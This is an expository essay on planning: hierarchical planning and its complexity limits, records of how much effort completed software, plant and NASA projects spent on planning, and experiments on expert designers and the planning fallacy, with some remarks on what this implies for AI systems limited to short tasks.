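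This property is one of a set of assumptions that Craig Knoblock, in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, identified as sufficient to reduce search from exponential to linear in the length of the plan. He conceded in *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* that the assumptions would be difficult to guarantee in general. The saving also depends on how much the planner would otherwise search. Knoblock's *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi* (1990) found an exponential gain over a program that examines every possibility in order, but a smaller one over a program that follows one line until it fails. By the same reasoning, an expert who goes nearly straight to the answer gains little from hierarchical planning.

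Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, worked out what happens when the downward refinement property fails. They suppose that there are up to m ways to fill in each abstract plan at the next level, and that any plan can be filled in with probability p. The search is linear when p is 1, and also when p is below 1/m, because bad plans then fail almost at once. In between, a bad plan can last for several levels, and the planner may do a great deal of detailed work on it before it fails. Their estimate of the extra work in this range contains a factor of about (pm)^n for n levels. (This is probably too high, since it assumes that a plan that will eventually fail is as likely as any other to reach the next level.) They add that m is usually large, so p is seldom below 1/m in real hierarchies. In their experiments, abstraction sometimes made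 the planner slower.

When hierarchies had the same probabilities in a different order, those in which plans became easier to fill in towards the bottom usually did better, because planners then rarely completed most of a plan before it failed. In the piano example, planners would measure the stairs before booking a van.

These savings all require planners to be able to fill each gap separately. In the 12-step example, if two of the four gaps affect each other, the program has to search for their six steps together, and the total rises from 108 sequences to 3^6 + 27 + 27 = 783. The total is 19,710 if three gaps interact, and returns to 531,441 if all four do. METR uses a version of this condition when it requires that nobody can trivially split a single long task into independent parts. The harm from ignoring a few interactions depends heavily on how many there are.

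Even a hierarchy with the downward refinement property can be a bad one. Bäckström and Jonsson (1995), in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, describe a problem that amounts to a row of switches in pairs, all off at the start. To turn on one switch of a pair, both switches of the pair below must be on. For the other, both must be off. The goal is to have the top pair on. A planner who starts with the switch that needs "off" below can turn it on at no extra cost and then work through the lower switches once. A planner who takes the two in the opposite order has to turn everything below on and then off again, and the same doubling happens at every level. For n switches, the first hierarchy gives a plan of n steps, and the second gives one of

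2^(n/2 + 1) − 2

steps. With 20 switches that is 20 steps against 2,046. Both planners can fill in every abstract plan they write, so nothing warns the second that the hierarchy is a bad one. A standard planner with no hierarchy and a simple rule of thumb solves the problem quickly.

### Whether there is a plan at all

STRIPS, a planning language from the early 1970s, describes a situation as a list of facts that are each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and postconditions, which hold after it. Thirty facts allow 2^30 situations, or about a billion. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. The problem is therefore as hard as any that a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory that grows as some fixed power of the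 problem's size. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, though nobody has proved that a faster method can't exist.

Planning remains difficult even when the actions are simple. Bylander's result holds even if no action has more than two preconditions and two postconditions, as Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) note in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*. They study actions with only one of each, and the exact difficulty of that case is still unknown.

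A STRIPS planner gets no advice on how to divide the work. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning adds this advice as methods, each of which replaces a task with smaller tasks, so it is the formal model most similar to a work breakdown. Adding methods does not make planning easier in general. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) analyses how the difficulty depends on the form of the tasks and compares it with STRIPS. In the general case HTN planning is undecidable, which means no program can always tell whether a plan exists, no matter how long it runs.

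Methods also restrict the planner, because a sequence of actions counts as a solution only if the methods can produce it. The problem can be undecidable when a task can contain another copy of itself, so that the tree can grow without limit, and steps from different branches can interleave. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* shows that the problem becomes decidable if the planner may also insert tasks that no method calls for. In an ordinary work breakdown, every task is smaller than the one above it, so the tree must end. A planner with a fixed library of methods could in principle check every possible tree, although there may be far too many to check in practice.

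### Short plans for long executions

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three rods and a stack of discs on one of them, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another rod, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. *SmartPlay* (2023), a collection of games for testing language models, gives the standard solution in three lines. To move n discs from rod A to rod C:

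1. Move the top n − 1 discs from A to B.
2. Move the largest disc from A to C.
3. Move the n − 1 discs from B to C.

The first and third lines repeat the whole plan with one disc fewer. If T(n) is the number of moves for n discs, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, which gives T(n) = 2^n − 1. Twenty discs need 1,048,575 moves. At one move a second, eight hours a day and five days a week, a plan that takes a minute to write takes more than seven weeks to carry out.

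So writing a plan can take very little time compared with carrying it out. The plan still has to look ahead correctly through all million moves, which is possible because the rules are complete and nothing unexpected happens. Researchers have often used the puzzle as an example, and according to Montgomery and Durfee it meets all the assumptions behind the savings from hierarchy. These conditions make it about as favourable a case as anyone could construct.

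Execution can still be hard. To have an even chance of finishing the 20 discs without a mistake, the executor must average no more than about one mistake in 1.5 million moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that language models working alone usually succeed with up to five or six discs and almost always fail with more, although a system built from such models completed more than a million moves without an error.

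The plan also lets a newcomer start at any step. Bob can work out which disc moves at step 700,000 without Alice's notes. He counts how many times 2 divides 700,000, which is five, and adds one, so the sixth-smallest disc moves.

A plan like the one above consists of macros, which are named sequences of actions that can contain other macros. In *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, Bäckström and Jonsson (2012) proved that whenever a plan has a short description of this kind, an executor can find any step quickly without writing out the rest. They also proved that some long plans have no short description. Their simplest example is a counter that ticks from 0 to 2^n − 1, with a lamp that the planner may leave on or off at each tick. There are 2^(2^n − 1) different plans, and for n = 20, specifying one takes 1,048,575 bits. There are far fewer short descriptions than plans,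 so nearly all of these plans have no short description.

This doesn't matter if any plan will do, since "always leave the lamp off" is short. So they asked whether every solvable problem has at least one convenient plan. They built planning problems from logical puzzles in which one has to decide whether a list of conditions can all be true together. The first action of any valid plan declares whether the puzzle has a solution, and the remaining actions prove it. A valid plan always exists, but a method that could quickly find just the first action for every problem of this kind would also solve every such puzzle quickly. That would imply P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists believe is false. The difficulty in these problems is all in one early decision, much as it was with the shop's choice of identifier,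 so dividing up the later work doesn't help.

Other problems in the paper have plans that are easy to follow but hard to pick up partway through. In one family, only one action is possible at each step, so "do the only thing you can" is a complete plan. The forced sequence works through every logical puzzle of a given size and records each answer at a known position. Anyone who could look up an arbitrary step from a short description could also read off the answers, which Bäckström and Jonsson show is impossible unless a widely held assumption similar to P ≠ NP is false. Bob can't work out the situation at step 700,000 from the plan, so he can take over there only if Alice tells him the exact situation she has reached.

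An executor who doesn't already trust a short plan must also verify it, which can be as hard as solving the original problem. A steady supply of next steps doesn't show that a plan is making progress, either. For problems in which every action can be reversed, Bäckström and Jonsson describe a short program that always produces the next action promptly and eventually reaches the goal. It does and undoes pointless actions while a slow planner works out the next useful one. Their earlier paper, *Limits for Compact Representation of Plans* (2011), argues that translating a planning problem into another kind of problem is unlikely to get around these limits.

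### Computations without a shortcut

Several of these results rest on unproven assumptions, such as P ≠ NP. The time hierarchy theorem needs no such assumption. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published the first version in 1965. A later version applies to the standard theoretical model of a computer and compares two time limits, f(n) and g(n), for an input of length n. If f is well-behaved and g(n) log g(n) becomes negligible beside f(n) as n grows, then some yes-or-no problems can be solved in about f(n) steps but not in about g(n) steps. For example, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps, but no program can solve them in n² steps for every input. For an input of a thousand symbols, n³ is a billion and n² is a million.

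The proof constructs such a problem. Let D be a program that takes the text of any program M, runs M on that same text for up to f(n) steps, and gives the opposite answer if M finishes. Suppose some much faster program always gave the same answer as D. When D receives the text of that program, with enough padding to make it long, the faster program finishes within the limit and D gives the opposite answer, which contradicts the assumption. The logarithm accounts for the extra time D needs to run another program step by step.

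This limits how far ahead a planner can see. If the second half of a project depends on the result of such a computation, no method of prediction can always give the planner that result in substantially less time than the computation takes. The planner can write a branch for each answer, or wait and replan. The plan for the computation itself is still easy to write, since "run this program for a month" is one line. The computation is also easy to divide into short tasks, because one machine can stop after an hour and another can continue from the contents of its memory. So a project's plan can take almost no time to write, and the work can divide perfectly into short tasks, even when nobody can foresee the result.

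### What worst cases leave out

These theorems are about how difficulty grows with problem size across an infinite family of problems, so no theorem about PSPACE implies that planning a particular database move is hard. "Worst case" also means only that some problems in the family are hard, and those could all be contrived problems built out of logical puzzles.

There is evidence that many planning problems are much easier. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner define the width of a problem as, roughly, how many facts a planner has to keep track of together. Their search method ignores a situation unless it contains a combination of facts that hasn't come up before. With 100 facts and a width of 2, it keeps at most about 5,000 of the 2^100 situations. They show that many of the standard test problems have a small width when the goal is a single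 fact. In *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, Bonet and Geffner (2023) observe that there was still no good explanation of why so many problems have a small width. Most real projects have several goals, so the planner also has to find an order in which to achieve them, which brings back the problem of the switches.

People can't solve large worst-case problems either, yet they often finish month-long projects. This may be partly because they choose projects they can see how to do and accept plans that are far from the best. They also change the goal when it proves too hard. For example, a shop that can't work out how to move its accounts without closing can close for a night. An exact planner isn't allowed to do any of these things.

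Ordinary projects can also be harder than the theory in this section, which assumes that the planner knows every possible action and exactly what each will do. The shop's engineer would have had to look at the data to find the shared email addresses, because searching through every sequence of actions in her model of the database would not have revealed them.

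## How much effort completed projects spent on planning

The planning tree in the last section took 13% as much time as the work below it, but that figure depends on the invented session length of one hour. Records of finished projects show what people actually spent. Some count effort (hours worked), some count money and some count calendar time, and planning's share of the same project can differ greatly between these measures. For example, two people who meet for an hour a day for a month use 40 hours of effort and 20 working days of calendar time. Time spent writing a plan counts as effort. In a one-month project of 20 working days, every 5% is one day.

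### Software

COCOMO II, a model for estimating software costs that Barry Boehm and colleagues published in 2000, has standard percentages for each phase. For every 100 hours of development, from high-level design to the end of testing, the model adds 7 hours beforehand for plans and requirements (the range is 2 to 15) and 12 afterwards for handing over the software. High-level design takes 17 of the 100 hours. If the whole project took a 20-day month, plans and requirements would take 1.2 days and high-level design another 2.9. The shop's design document, which took two days, covers parts of both.

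In 2008, Yang, He and colleagues compared COCOMO's percentages with the records of 75 industry projects in a Chinese benchmarking database. They found considerable differences in requirements, design and handover. In these projects, planning and requirements took about 16% of the effort on average, and design took about 15%. Together they took about 31%, roughly one and a half times the share in COCOMO, though phases with similar names don't always cover the same work.

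The mix of work also changes with the size of the project. According to Jones's *Estimating Software Costs*, coding takes about 60% of the effort on projects of under a thousand lines, but often less than 15% on systems of over a million lines. Much of the remaining work is testing, documentation and management, so these figures don't show how fast planning grows. But they are a reason to doubt that planning stays a fixed share of the work.

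Some estimation methods depend on planning taking a stable share of a project's effort. *Revisiting Software Development Effort Estimation* describes one that estimates total effort by dividing the effort spent on requirements by the share they usually take. In its example, requirements have taken 40 person-months and usually account for 25% of a project, so the whole project should take 160 person-months. This wouldn't work well if the share varied as widely as it does in COCOMO, where one day of planning could precede anywhere from about seven to fifty days of development.

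Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, gave a rule of thumb for scheduling software projects in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975): a third of the time for planning, a sixth for coding and half for testing. These are fractions of calendar time. Planning usually takes a larger share of calendar time than of effort because fewer people work on it. In the COCOMO estimation model, plans and requirements take 7% as much effort as the development that follows but 16 to 24% as much time. Brooks thought a third was more than most projects allowed for planning, but barely enough for a solid specification and too little for research into entirely new techniques.

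There is little public data on how much effort projects spend on planning. Shape of Code's *Huge effort data-set for project phases* (2017) pointed to a paper by Yong Wang and Jing Zhang with about ten times as much data on effort by phase as all the public sources combined. In 2021, Derek Jones and William Nichols analysed a newer collection of about 62,000 tasks from 45 software projects. It includes the time developers spent on each task and the task's place in a work breakdown. All the teams followed the same, unusually disciplined method, so they may not be typical.

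### Industrial plants

The Construction Industry Institute, a research body whose members include companies that own and build industrial plants, studies "front-end planning". This is roughly the work between having an idea for a plant and deciding to pay for a full design. It usually accounts for a few per cent of the project's cost. At 3%, the equivalent would be about five hours of a working month.

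Planning a plant takes much longer when measured in calendar time. In *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) collected detailed records of 44 plants in the United States and Canada for the research organisation RAND. On average, research and development lasted 25 months, project definition 14, engineering design 20, construction 24 and start-up 7. Project definition settles the plant's size, layout, main equipment and usually its site. Engineering design then produces the drawings needed to build it.

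On average, research and definition together took 39 months, well over the 24 months for construction. Projects varied widely, with research taking from 0 to 170 months and definition from 0 to 54. The stages can also overlap, and construction usually begins when the design is less than half complete.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and the journalist Dan Gardner argue in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) that long planning followed by quick delivery is the best way to run a project. One of their examples is the film studio Pixar, where directors spend years trying out a story in rough drawings with temporary voices before the expensive animation begins. A bad idea is cheap to throw away at that stage, and a short delivery leaves less time for something to go wrong. Of the more than 16,000 projects in Flyvbjerg's database, only 8.5% met their targets for both cost and time, and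 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. These figures are good evidence that plans often fail, but weaker evidence for slow planning, since they don't compare projects that planned for a long time with projects that didn't.

In the table below, the calendar shares for the RAND plants treat the five stages as if they followed one another without overlapping.

| Source | What counts as planning | Unit | Share | Days in a 20-day month |
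|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOMO II | Plans and requirements | Effort | 6% | 1.2 |
| COCOMO II | The same, plus high-level design | Effort | 20% | 4.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Planning and requirements | Effort | 16% | 3.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | The same, plus design | Effort | 31% | 6.2 |
| Construction Industry Institute | Front-end planning | Cost | about 3% | 0.6 |
| Merrow and colleagues | Engineering design | Cost | 10% or more | 2 or more |
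| Brooks | Planning | Calendar | 33% | 6.7 |
| Merrow and colleagues | Project definition | Calendar | 16% | 3.1 |
| Merrow and colleagues | Research and definition | Calendar | 43% | 8.7 |

"Hours or days" is about right for planning a month of work by any of these measures, although the days can add up to most of two weeks. But the measures are shares of total effort, so longer projects need more planning time. At 16% of the effort, planning takes 26 hours for one month of work and 256 hours for ten months. An AI system limited to short tasks could manage 256 hours of planning only in separate sessions.

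### Early spending and later overruns at NASA

If projects that plan more also go better, that would be some evidence that planning helps. The best-known attempt to show this is a chart by Werner Gruhl, who worked in the NASA comptroller's office. For about 30 NASA programmes, he compared the share of the budget spent on defining the programme before development with its eventual overrun. The programmes that spent least on definition tended to overrun most, and a curve through the points accounts for about half the variation. Engineers often cite the chart to support spending around 10% on definition, or two days in a month.

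In *The critical role of advanced technology investments*, Mankins draws a similar lesson from NASA's statistics. He writes that overruns still happened when the agency had properly funded studies of alternative designs and development of the new technology, but they tended to be much smaller. On this view, the benefit comes partly from the technology work, much of which happens before anyone writes the plan for a particular spacecraft.

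Later studies did not find Gruhl's pattern. The National Research Council's *Controlling Cost Growth of NASA Earth and Space Science Missions* (2010) reviewed ten earlier studies and related analyses and lists their results in an appendix, *Findings and Recommendations from Primary References*. A 2007 study of 15 missions and a 2009 study of 30 both found no discernible correlation between how well a mission kept to its budget and the share of its funds spent in Phase B, the preliminary design stage. With 15 missions, a correlation has to be above about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, so one as strong as Gruhl's would probably have shown up, but a modest one might not have. The comparison isn't exact, because Gruhl also counted earlier definition work.

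The 2007 study did find a possible link between low cost growth and finishing a substantial amount of work before the critical design review, when engineers check the detailed design. The share of funds spent by that review made no discernible difference. How much a team has worked out by a certain date may therefore matter more than how much it has spent. A team can spend heavily on Phase B because it is careful or because it is stuck. Six of the sources reviewed, including the 2007 study, still recommended more time and money for the early phases.

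The average overrun in these studies varies from 23% to 77%, partly because the studies use different starting points. The later the first estimate, the smaller the overrun. In a sample of 40 missions, 11 accounted for 80% of the cost growth in dollars. The sample includes Gravity Probe B, a test of general relativity launched in 2004 after about 40 years of development. The sample's data on it start in 1994, after NASA had spent $128 million on its concepts and technology, so the figures leave out that earlier work.

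### Plans for plants that nobody had built before

Merrow and colleagues are more useful here because they measured how much the planners knew rather than how much they had spent. They studied why early cost estimates for new kinds of plants were so often too low. The US Department of Energy paid for the study because it was interested in plants that make fuel from coal and shale.

Thirty-four companies supplied the data under secrecy agreements. The plants cost an average of $175 million each in 1980 dollars, and each record had about 400 items. The cost analysis used 106 estimates for 40 plants, from rough figures made during research to detailed ones made when the engineering was nearly complete. Merrow and colleagues first removed the effects of inflation, deliberate changes in what a plant would produce, new regulations, strikes and bad weather. Together these explained only about a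 quarter of the average underestimate, though managers often blamed them for their overruns.

After these corrections, estimates made during research still averaged only 49% of the actual cost. Estimates at the end of project definition averaged 78%, and the last ones, made with firm prices from suppliers, averaged 93%. The industry expected even the earliest estimates to be right on average and to fall within 40% of the actual cost.

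Most of the variation between estimates fitted this formula, where E is the estimate and A is the actual cost:

E / A = 1.12 − 0.0030N − 0.021I − 0.011S + 0.0011C − kD

- N is the percentage of the estimated cost in technology that nobody had used commercially.
- I is the engineers' rating, from 0 to 5, of how much trouble they had with impurities during development.
- S is the number of steps in the process.
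- C is the percentage of three easily forgotten items, such as land and the initial stock of materials, that the estimate included.
- D measures how well the planners had defined the project, from 2 (fully) to 8 (not at all). It combines the state of the engineering with how much they knew about the site, including its soil and its environmental and safety requirements.
- k is 0.064 if the process was still in research and development, and 0.040 if it had got further than that.

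The formula accounts for 83% of the variation, with a typical error of about 8 percentage points. To see what it implies, suppose a company estimates that a plant will cost $100 million, and I, S and C have their average values. The expected final cost is:

| | Well defined (D = 3) | Poorly defined (D = 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No new technology | $108 million | $130 million |
| Half new technology | $128 million | $220 million |

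In the bottom right-hand case the process is still in research and development, while in the other three it is further along. Better definition makes the estimate for the new plant far more accurate, but the error is still larger than for a conventional plant. In this sample, no estimate reached full definition until research on the process was complete. A company therefore had to do the research, which took more than two years on average, before it could get from $220 million to $128 million, and spending longer on the plan alone wasn't enough.

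I think this is the most relevant result in the records on whether plans for unprecedented work can be good. It suggests they can be fairly good once someone has done enough of the work to learn how the new part behaves, so prior work has to replace some of the look-ahead.

Companies could also use the formula to correct an estimate long before construction, since most of its inputs are available by then. But planners who know that a new plant will probably cost twice the estimate still don't know which tank will corrode, so a correct budget doesn't give them a correct plan. Merrow and colleagues observe that such problems often look obvious afterwards, and give the example "Everybody knows that stuff turns into concrete".

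The study also measured how much the plants produced. In months 7 to 12 after start-up, 43 plants averaged 72% of their planned capacity. The nine with no new steps averaged 94%, and the others 66%. In the fitted model, each new step reduced output by about 10 percentage points, whether the step was cheap or expensive, and handling mainly solids reduced it by another 18 points.

To size each piece of equipment, engineers need to know how much material and energy will flow through it. They can take the equations for these flows from existing plants or derive them from theory. Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of equations taken from existing plants raised output by about 3 points. If the last of ten steps is new, the engineers already know nearly all the flows, but if the first is new, they have to make assumptions about what will reach the other nine. The shop's choice of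 identifier was an early step of this kind, and in a plant, too, engineers usually don't discover the design faults they missed until start-up.

The coefficients warrant caution. Merrow and colleagues chose the variables from a much larger set because they fitted these plants well, so the formula would probably do worse on new ones. The 106 estimates are not independent, since most plants supplied two or more. The engineers rated their trouble with impurities after the plants were complete, when they knew how the projects had turned out. The formula also predicts the accuracy of an estimate, which is not the same as the success of the project. Better definition may lead a company to expect a cost it would have had to pay anyway.

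### Why the records are hard to interpret

Accountants book work to the phase in which it happens. If engineers redesign a pipe during construction, the cost counts as construction. When the shop's engineer spends part of the third week choosing a new identifier, she probably records that time as "database migration". Records by phase therefore don't count much of the replanning as planning, and the shares in the table are likely to be too low for planning as a whole. Jones points out that some activities don't belong to a single phase. Project management, for example, runs from the start of requirements work to the end of the project.

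Well-run companies may also plan more and overrun less without the planning causing the smaller overruns. In the RAND study, companies that seemed to estimate better had fixed rules about how fully a project had to be defined before managers would approve any money. Those companies may also have had better engineers. Merrow and colleagues collected some facts about management, but found no relationships strong enough to correct for. Myers and Devey (1984) later studied management at the same plants in *How Management Practices Can Affect Project Outcomes*, but called their analysis exploratory because they had so little data on it.

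Arithmetic alone can produce a similar pattern. Suppose two projects each have a budget of $100 million and spend $10 million of it on planning. One finishes on budget, and the other ends up costing $200 million. As a share of final cost, the first spent 10% on planning and the second 5%, so it looks as if the second overran because it planned too little. Comparisons of planning with overruns therefore have to measure planning as a share of the original budget.

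Abandoned projects are mostly missing from these figures, which can make planning's share look smaller than it is. The RAND analysis of performance, for example, covers only plants that were built and started up, not the companies' abandoned proposals. If a company plans two similar projects for 20 days each, cancels one and spends 80 days carrying out the other, the finished project shows 20 days of planning out of 100. Across both projects, the company spent 40 days out of 120 on planning, or a third. Some cancellations are good decisions that planning made possible, and records of completed projects leave out this benefit.

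Most of the detailed records come from very large projects. Merrow, McDonnell and Arguden (1988), in *Understanding the Outcomes of Mega-Projects*, studied 52 civilian projects that cost from $500 million to over $10 billion. Such projects need permits, contracts and agreement between many organisations, which take months and have no equivalent in the shop. But an engineer planning a month of her own work has nobody to check her estimate, and experiments have found that people often misjudge how long even small tasks will take.

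## Experiments on people who plan, with and without experience

One reason people misjudge work is that they haven't done it before. Several influential writers on software go further and argue that nobody can plan work well until they have done it or something very similar. If they are right, an AI system would have to get the equivalent of the engineer's six years at the shop from its training or other people's notes, or do much of the work in order to plan it.

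"Experience" could mean domain experience or general design skill. Domain experience is familiarity with one sort of product, such as compilers or customer databases. General design skill is what a person learns from designing many different things and can apply to a new one.

### The argument for building first

In *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* (1970), Royce, who had spent years working mostly on software for planning spacecraft missions, advised teams writing a completely new program to build it twice and give the customer the second version. A team can't calculate precisely how fast its program will run or how much storage it will need, and finds out only when it tests the program near the end of the project. If the results are bad, a patch won't fix them. The team has to redesign the program, and the project may take up to twice as long or cost up to twice as much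 as planned.

A small trial version lets people make these discoveries earlier. Royce suggested a ten-month trial for a 30-month project and a three-month trial for a 12-month one. In those proportions, the shop would spend 40 to 53 of its 160 hours on a trial, about three times as long as the engineer spent on her document. Royce thought that unaided human judgment about program design was "invariably and seriously optimistic". But he also wanted unusual people for the shorter trial, with an intuitive sense of where the trouble would be, so a trial doesn't remove the need for experience.

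Fred Brooks made the same recommendation in 1975 when he wrote "plan to throw one away; you will, anyhow". He borrowed the idea from chemical engineers, who take a process from the laboratory to a pilot plant before they build a factory. In his example, which *The Mythical Man-Month (Part 3)* (Anderson, 2000) repeats for students, engineers try a desalination process at 10,000 gallons a day before they build a plant for two million.

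Brooks (1995) later withdrew this advice in *The Mythical Man-Month after 20 Years*, calling it "too simplistic" because it assumes that a team builds a whole system before finding out what is wrong with it. He now preferred to start with a program that runs but does almost nothing, and to add one function at a time so that users can try it early. The team then doesn't have to plan as far ahead for each decision, but it has to keep planning throughout the project.

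Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, doubted written plans for a different reason. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding of how the program deals with the part of the world it is for. People who have this understanding, which he calls a theory, can explain why each part of the program is as it is and see how to fit in a change.

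His best example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. Group A had written one, and group B wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger language. Group B received the annotated code and full documentation, and could ask group A for advice. In several major cases, group B proposed additions that would have ruined the simplicity of the design and made no use of facilities the documentation discussed at length. Members of group A spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

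Naur concludes that rebuilding a theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible", though he thinks the need to do so rarely arises. Someone with the theory recognises when a new demand resembles something the program already does, and in his view nobody can write down criteria for such resemblances, just as nobody can for recognising a face. This part of the argument seems weak, because people learn to recognise faces from photographs without criteria, and students learn from worked examples which method suits which problem. Naur also says that the quality of a programmer's theory depends largely on familiarity with model solutions to typical problems. The compiler case is better evidence than the general argument, but it also shows that group B could finish the job with occasional advice.

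Parnas and Clements, in *A Rational Design Process* (1986), agree that nobody designs software by working steadily down from a statement of what it should do. Customers don't know exactly what they want. Designers learn many of the necessary facts only as they build, and some of those facts invalidate the design. Even when designers have the facts, there are too many details to keep in mind.

Their remedy is to fake it. The team tries to follow the ideal order and, whenever it discovers a mistake, rewrites the documents as if the corrected design had been the original. They compare this to the way mathematicians publish a polished proof instead of the first one they found. A later reader could easily think the team had foreseen everything, so finished design documents are poor evidence of how far ahead planners can see.

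Parnas and Clements are more hopeful than Naur about newcomers. They want the team to record every alternative it rejected, with the reasons, so that new programmers don't depend completely on the old staff. They also keep dividing the work until each assignment is small enough to discard and start again if its programmer leaves. Such a project would pass the test in which Bob replaces Alice, at least for the assignments at the bottom of the tree.

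### Designing something for the first time

Around 1980, psychologists began recording software designers as they thought aloud. In *The Processes Involved in Designing Software* (1981), Jeffries, Turner and colleagues asked small groups of experts and students to design a program that makes the index of a book. Both groups started by dividing the problem into parts, as in a work breakdown, but the experts were better at it. They went through more levels of division and usually divided every part of the design to one level before going deeper. They also compared alternative solutions, which the students rarely did.

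That comparison can't separate domain experience from general skill, because the experts had more of both. Adelson, Littman and Soloway came closer to separating them in *A Model of Expert Design* (1984). They asked three designers, each with at least eight years of commercial work, to design an electronic mail system in enough detail for professional programmers to write it. None had designed a mail system before, but they were used to designing other communications systems.

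Each designer took nearly two hours, divided in much the same way. They spent about ten minutes describing how a user would see the system and another ten working out their assumptions, such as whether the number of users was fixed. They then spent about 80 minutes on the design and ended with a short discussion. Throughout, they ran the unfinished system in their heads to see whether it would work. This is hard if one part is detailed and another is only a name, so they kept all the parts at about the same level of detail and made notes of smaller points for later. One of them refused to settle any detail early because he expected to have to change it.

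This is good evidence that people can write a plan quickly even for a product they have never built. The two hours depended on the three designers' combined experience of at least 24 years, and Adelson and colleagues think the designers found their solutions largely by searching their memories for ones that fitted. Nobody then built the three mail systems, so we don't know how well the designers looked ahead.

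A follow-up by Adelson and Soloway, *The Role of Domain Experience in Software Design* (1985), found that designers used different skills on more familiar tasks than on less familiar ones. Later researchers took the results to mean that experts have some fairly general strategies, such as mentally simulating a design, but that these are specific to software design and wouldn't necessarily help someone design a bridge.

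The clearest result on general skill and domain experience comes from outside software. Schraagen, in *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design* (1993), recorded people with different amounts of expertise as they designed an experiment in an area they didn't know. The experts' general skill still let them divide the problem into smaller ones and solve these in a sensible order, but without domain experience their designs were considerably worse than those of experts who knew the area. If the same holds for AI systems, a tidy work breakdown is weak evidence that the system that wrote it understands the work.

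In *Designing the Design Process* (1990), Raymonde Guindon analysed the order in which three experienced designers worked when each had about two hours to design the software that controls a group of lifts. They often departed from a top-down order. While discussing the overall structure, a designer would suddenly work out the details of one part, and this sometimes revealed a requirement missing from the brief and changed the structure above that part. Linden Ball and Thomas Ormerod argued in 1995 that much of this behaviour is less haphazard than it looks, because experts mostly work level by level but go into detail when a part seems difficult and they want to know whether it is possible.

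That would fit the results from both experiments. The designers of the mail system knew communications software and could postpone the details, while a designer who is less familiar with the subject has to check some details before she can trust the top of the plan. With only three people in each study, though, the difference could also be due to the tasks or to personal habit. If Ball and Ormerod are right, the top-level session in a planning tree takes longest when the work is unfamiliar, because the planner can't yet tell which details are safe to ignore.

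In an earlier analysis, from 1987, Guindon, Herb Krasner and Bill Curtis looked at what goes wrong in sessions of this kind. One of the main problems was that designers lacked ready-made solutions for the type of system they were designing. Because memory is limited, they also lost track of subproblems they had put aside and found it hard to simulate many steps of a design in their heads. An AI system that can reread its notes and test code in seconds should have much less trouble with these memory problems than with a lack of ready-made solutions.

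A two-hour laboratory task may not represent a large project well. For *A field study of the software design process for large systems* (1988), Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe interviewed people from 17 large projects. They analyse three problems: few of the staff knew the application domain well, requirements kept changing or conflicted, and communication broke down. The interviews can't show how much better the projects would have gone with more knowledgeable planners, but they suggest that Schraagen's result isn't limited to the laboratory.

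### Specifying first or prototyping first

Barry Boehm, Terence Gray and Thomas Seewaldt ran one of the few experiments that compare planning with building. In *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (1984), seven small teams of graduate students each developed the same interactive program for estimating software costs. Four teams wrote requirements and design specifications before programming. The other three built a prototype, tried it out and then developed it into the final program.

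| | Specifying (4 teams) | Prototyping (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of product | about 3,400 lines | about 2,100 lines |
| Average effort | about 580 hours | about 325 hours |
| Performance | roughly equal | roughly equal |
| Rated better on | functionality, robustness, coherence of design | ease of use, ease of learning |

The prototyping teams needed 45% less effort, but both groups produced about six lines of code an hour, so nearly all of the saving came from building a smaller product. The result therefore supports Royce less strongly than the 45% suggests. Boehm and his colleagues suggested that it is easy to promise a feature in a specification because writing a sentence takes little effort, while somebody building a prototype notices at once how much work each feature takes. Some of the extra code was useful, since the specified products did somewhat more and coped better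 with bad input.

With only seven teams, one unusually good team could account for much of the difference between the averages. Even the clearest possible result, with every prototyping team using less effort than every specifying team, would happen by chance about 3% of the time, because there are 35 ways to choose three teams out of seven. The product was also small enough for one person to understand completely. Building it could show the students whether it was pleasant to use, but they didn't have to find out whether it was possible, because they were programming formulas that Boehm had already published.

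The result might well be different for a project with several teams. The specified designs were easier to integrate, and integration matters more when dozens of people or agents have to combine their work. In 1995 Scott Gordon and James Bieman reviewed 39 case studies of prototyping, nearly all of which reported success, but people seldom write up a prototype that didn't help.

### Predicting how long the work will take

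A planner can list the right tasks in the right order and still badly misjudge how long they will take. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term **planning fallacy** for people's tendency to expect a project to go better than similar projects have gone, even when they know about those projects.

For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses when they would hand them in. On average, the students predicted 34 days, with 27 if everything went as well as possible and 49 if everything went as badly as possible. They actually took an average of 56 days. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted, and fewer than half finished by their worst-case date.

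These figures are in calendar days, so the students may have been roughly right about the hours of work and wrong about how soon they would do it. An AI agent that works without interruption wouldn't make the second mistake. The worst-case figure is harder to explain this way, because the students were asked to imagine everything going wrong.

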